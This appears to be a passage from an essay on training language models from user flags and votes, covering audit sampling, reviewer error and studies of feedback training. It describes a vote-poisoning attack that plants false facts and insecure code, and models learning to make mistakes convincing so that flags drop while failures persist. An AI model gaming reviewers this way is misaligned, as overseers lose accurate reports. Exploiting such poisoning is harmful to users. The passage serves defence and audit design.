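Under full review, 5% of answers receive a penalty of one point, and the variance is only 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. A developer whose reviewers read only one answer in 100 therefore needs about 105 times as many answers to measure the average penalty equally well. The number of reviews is about the same, but a large operator can collect that many answers more easily than a small one. In a batch of 10,000 answers, reviewers would read about 100 and penalise about five failures. In roughly nine batches out of ten, they would penalise between two and eight, which corresponds to an apparent failure rate of 2% to 8%.

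Reviewing all the flags as well lowers the variance, because a flagged failure then costs one point every time instead of 100 points once in a hundred. With perfect reviewers, the variance becomes

f·[n·s + (1 − n·s)/q] − f²

At a reporting rate of 2%, that figure is 4.9, hardly better than with the audit alone. If users flagged half of all failures, it would be about 2.5. Making the flag easier to use can therefore make training less noisy, but only if it gets users to report a much larger share of failures.

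The large weights also magnify reviewers' mistakes. In a million answers, reviewers would confirm 1,000 flagged failures and find about 490 more in the audit, and those 490 would account for 98% of the total penalty. If reviewers also wrongly marked 2% of good answers as failures, the audit would add about 190 false failures, each counted 100 times. At two minutes each, a second reviewer could check all 680 failures marked in the audit in under 23 hours, before any of them entered training.

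Some developers will find a penalty of 100 too disruptive and cap it at 10. Hiding failures from users would then slightly reduce the average penalty. In the example, halving *n* would lower it by about 8%, while halving the failure rate would still halve it. The cap keeps most of the incentive to make fewer mistakes, but the penalties remain almost as noisy, relative to their average, as without it.

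### When reviewers miss the failure

Even when well-paid specialists review the answers, *r* can be well below 1. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then asked other contractors to review it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. AI critics, which are models that write comments on an answer's faults, caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. The two-minute reviews in the invented examples would be far too short for such work, and auditing 10,000 answers at 50 minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours.

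OpenAI trained one of these critics to find faults, and it identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". Training on such ratings teaches a model that the errors are acceptable. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. These critics date from 2024. Today's models should find more bugs, but they will also have to check more complicated code.

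An AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the model it reviews. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave an AI judge pairs of revised answers in which only the revision made with the user's complaint fixed the problem. When a strong model wrote the revisions, the judge preferred the corrected answer in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases from real conversations. The result for real conversations is less certain because the researchers had no reliable way to confirm which revision fixed the problem. Revisions made without the complaint contained a larger share of changes to style, which may have swayed the judge.

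The researchers also tested whether a model is bad at judging revisions when it cannot correct the errors itself. Gemini 3 Flash chose the right revision from a smaller model 87.7% of the time on problems it could fix without help, and 72.2% of the time on problems it could fix only with the user's complaint. A different reviewer model may help, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than Gemini 3 Flash at judging the errors that Flash had failed to fix.

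To measure *r*, the developer can plant errors in the review queue and count how many the reviewers find. This test may give too favourable a result after training, because the model's remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss. A slower panel that includes specialists should therefore recheck some of the answers that reviewers approved, using source documents and evidence of what happened to the user.

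### Tests on real conversations

Researchers have trained models on users' typed reactions and found gains, but much smaller ones than the amount of feedback might suggest. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* used two large collections of real conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, to test three ways of training two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B:

- making answers that drew praise more likely and answers that drew complaints less likely
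- having GPT-4o-mini write a new answer that took the complaint into account, then training on it
- having GPT-4o-mini write a new answer without seeing the complaint, then training on that

Training on praise and complaints alone gave mixed results. With WildChat data, Mistral improved on both MT-Bench (80 short two-part questions) and WildBench (longer, harder requests from real users). Vicuna barely changed on MT-Bench and got worse on WildBench.

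Showing GPT-4o-mini the users' complaints when it rewrote answers helped on easy questions but hurt on hard ones. The researchers trained Mistral on 20,000 rewritten WildChat answers. On MT-Bench, which has the easier questions, Mistral scored 6.32 if GPT-4o-mini had seen the complaints and 5.77 if it had not. On WildBench, which has the harder ones, it scored 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without them. Training on new answers to randomly chosen conversations produced a higher WildBench score of 56.2. One explanation the researchers suggest is that a model trained to guess unstated wishes follows clear instructions less closely.

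Some of the noise comes from users. People who praised an answer had sent slightly more toxic requests than average, and some were praising the model for doing something it should have refused. A developer who trains on praise without reading the conversations would reinforce those answers. The software used to detect feedback also added noise. On fully labelled conversations, it detected 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked contained none.

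Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the feedback is better than such results suggest, because AI judges often fail to recognise the corrections it produces. This could explain part of the poor WildBench result, since GPT-4 scored those answers. But they tested revised answers without training a model on them, so the disagreement about training remains open.

#### Meta's filtered feedback

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Meta obtained larger gains by filtering the feedback. They estimated that users were trying again with some kind of feedback in 26.5% of their messages in WildChat. They had Llama-3.1-8B revise its answer in response to each of these messages. After discarding any revision that a separate reward model scored below the original, and removing poor-quality examples with another filter, they trained Llama to prefer the remaining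 revisions to the originals.

An AI judge compared the model's answers with the ChatGPT answers that users had received. It preferred the model's answers 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% after. Ten people also compared the trained and untrained models on 50 messages each, and preferred the trained one 72.6% of the time.

Most of this gain did not depend on what users had said. When the researchers had the model write new answers without seeing the feedback and otherwise trained it the same way, the judge preferred 46.3% of its answers. The feedback therefore accounts for about six of the 19.5 points gained. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of instruction-following, the feedback raised the score only from 34.7% to 35.2%.

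Filtering made a much larger difference. Training on the revisions gained 2.5 points on the researchers' test with real users' requests and 3.3 on standard tests without the quality filters, compared with 23.4 and 17.7 with them. The reward model did part of a reviewer's job here, and its errors would pass into training. Jin and colleagues also found that training on 1,268 users with a few conversations each worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten users. An operator whose flags come mostly from a few users can therefore expect less benefit from training on them.

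The ChatGPT answers in WildChat were not suitable for training Llama, so the researchers had Llama write replacements. The users' complaints therefore referred to answers that were no longer in the training data, which may have made the complaints less useful.

In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues came closer to training on confirmed flags. They took 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems, in which people had marked the faulty steps, and simulated users who pointed to a faulty step without correcting it. Training on solutions revised in response to these flags raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. This suggests that an accurate flag can be useful even if the user cannot supply the right answer. But the researchers did not test revisions made without the flags, so some of the gain may come from practice at revising.

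#### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's next message to judge each word of the previous answer. The model calculates how likely it was to write each word, then calculates this again as if it had already seen the user's reply. The training signal for a word is

log(probability given the reply ÷ original probability)

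Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an extra word from 0.5 to 0.1 (invented numbers), the signal for that word is about −1.6, and training makes it less likely. When the user moves on to another subject instead, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing.

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that earlier researchers had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved modestly on all five main tests, including from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 14.0% to 15.5% on hard maths and coding questions. When they used 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, its AlpacaEval score still rose to 50.7%, but its maths and coding score fell to 13.4%. With the selected conversations, the smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but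 lost 1.2 on maths and coding.

The method has no way to check whether a complaint is fair, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it does not distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. In simulations, the model adapted to one user's taste, and after 50 exchanges a judge preferred the new style more than 85% of the time. Such fast adaptation could be useful in a personal assistant, but in a shared model, one persistent user might also change the answers other people get.

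Learning from typed reactions also leaves out users who say nothing. The selected collection had about 20,000 conversations, but the researchers dropped 6,000 because the user never replied to the answer. A conversation in which the user believes a wrong dose and leaves would be among those dropped. None of these studies had people confirm the complaints or audit answers that drew no reaction, so they do not test whether a penalty of f·r works in practice.

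### False knowledge planted through votes

Some users may vote dishonestly to change the model. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, show that someone with an ordinary account could do this by getting a model to produce false statements and voting for them. If the developer trains on the votes, the model may repeat those statements to other users.

The researchers simulated such attacks on two small open models. In one test, they mixed 200 malicious votes with 1,800 ordinary ones. After training, the model chose a false description of an imaginary animal 65% of the time in multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. The number of malicious votes mattered more than their share. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious votes still had a large effect when mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, so a large user base may not dilute malicious votes enough to protect a model.

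False facts spread much less readily to open-ended answers. In a preliminary test, the model repeated the planted content in only 16% of such answers, even though half of the 10,000 votes were malicious. Votes for insecure code were more effective, leading the model to use the insecure pattern in 60% of open-ended programming answers. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer relying on such a test would probably miss the attack. The experiments do not show how well the attack would work on a commercial assistant, which may have other safeguards.

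Hillel and colleagues call for auditing and filtering but do not test a defence. The most direct safeguard against the attack is to let votes decide only what an expert reads. An attacker could then waste the expert's time, but could not make a false statement count as correct unless the expert also believed it. The safeguard has to cover praise as well as flags, because the attacker rewards false answers. The developer should also limit how much one person can contribute on any topic, although an attacker with many accounts could get around the limit.

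An AI filter is a weaker substitute for the expert, because filters backfired in some of the experiments with simulated users. A random audit is also unlikely to catch a planted fact that few people ask about, so it would help if the developer looked for unusual clusters of votes and tested the new version on those topics before release. A record of which votes went into each version would let the developer remove malicious votes and retrain.

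### Keeping an audit that training never sees

Developers usually hold back some data from training to check whether a model has learned something general or has merely memorised examples. Holding back flags in this way is useful but not enough. If a model learns to make its mistakes more convincing, users whose flags never entered training will miss those mistakes too, and their flags will fall along with everyone else's. The developer also needs a random audit that training never sees. The following procedure combines the two:

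1. Assign each user at random to a training group or an audit group, and keep every conversation from the audit group out of training. Splitting by user prevents one person's repeated complaints from ending up on both sides.
2. Give some users in each group the new version and leave the others on a fixed older one, so that both versions answer similar questions in the same weeks.
3. Draw a random sample of the audit group's answers from each version, whether or not anyone flagged them. Have reviewers judge them without knowing which version wrote them or whether a user objected.
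4. Compare the change in the failure rate with the change in the audit group's flag rate.
5. If flags have fallen much further than failures, stop the release and any further training on that reward.

If the old version has the invented failure rate of 5%, reviewing 2,000 answers from each version is enough to tell whether the new version makes half as many mistakes or makes just as many but users notice half as many of them. Reviewers would probably find between 36 and 64 failures from the new version if mistakes had halved, and between 81 and 119 if they hadn't changed. At two minutes each, the 4,000 reviews would take about 133 hours.

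Small changes are much harder to check. Confirming a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 4.5% with similar confidence would take more than 50,000 reviews of each version. No human audit of this kind could keep up with Jackson and colleagues' five-hour cycle. A developer working this fast can run automated tests on each update and use the human audit to compare the current version with one from several weeks earlier. Comparing each version only with the previous one could miss a slow decline.

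Choosing the version with the best audit result also makes its failure rate look lower than it is. If ten versions all have a true failure rate of 5% and reviewers judge 2,000 answers from each, the lowest measured rate will typically be about 4.2%. The developer should check the chosen version on a fresh sample.

The developer should also send some answers that reviewers approve to the slower panel. If reviewers find fewer failures than before but the panel does not, the model may have learned to satisfy reviewers, and the developer should stop training for that reason too.

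After stopping training, the developer should keep the older version in service and read the failures that nobody flagged, which may show what the reward encouraged. If the developer then uses those failures to change the reward, the next audit needs a new sample, because the old one has become training material.
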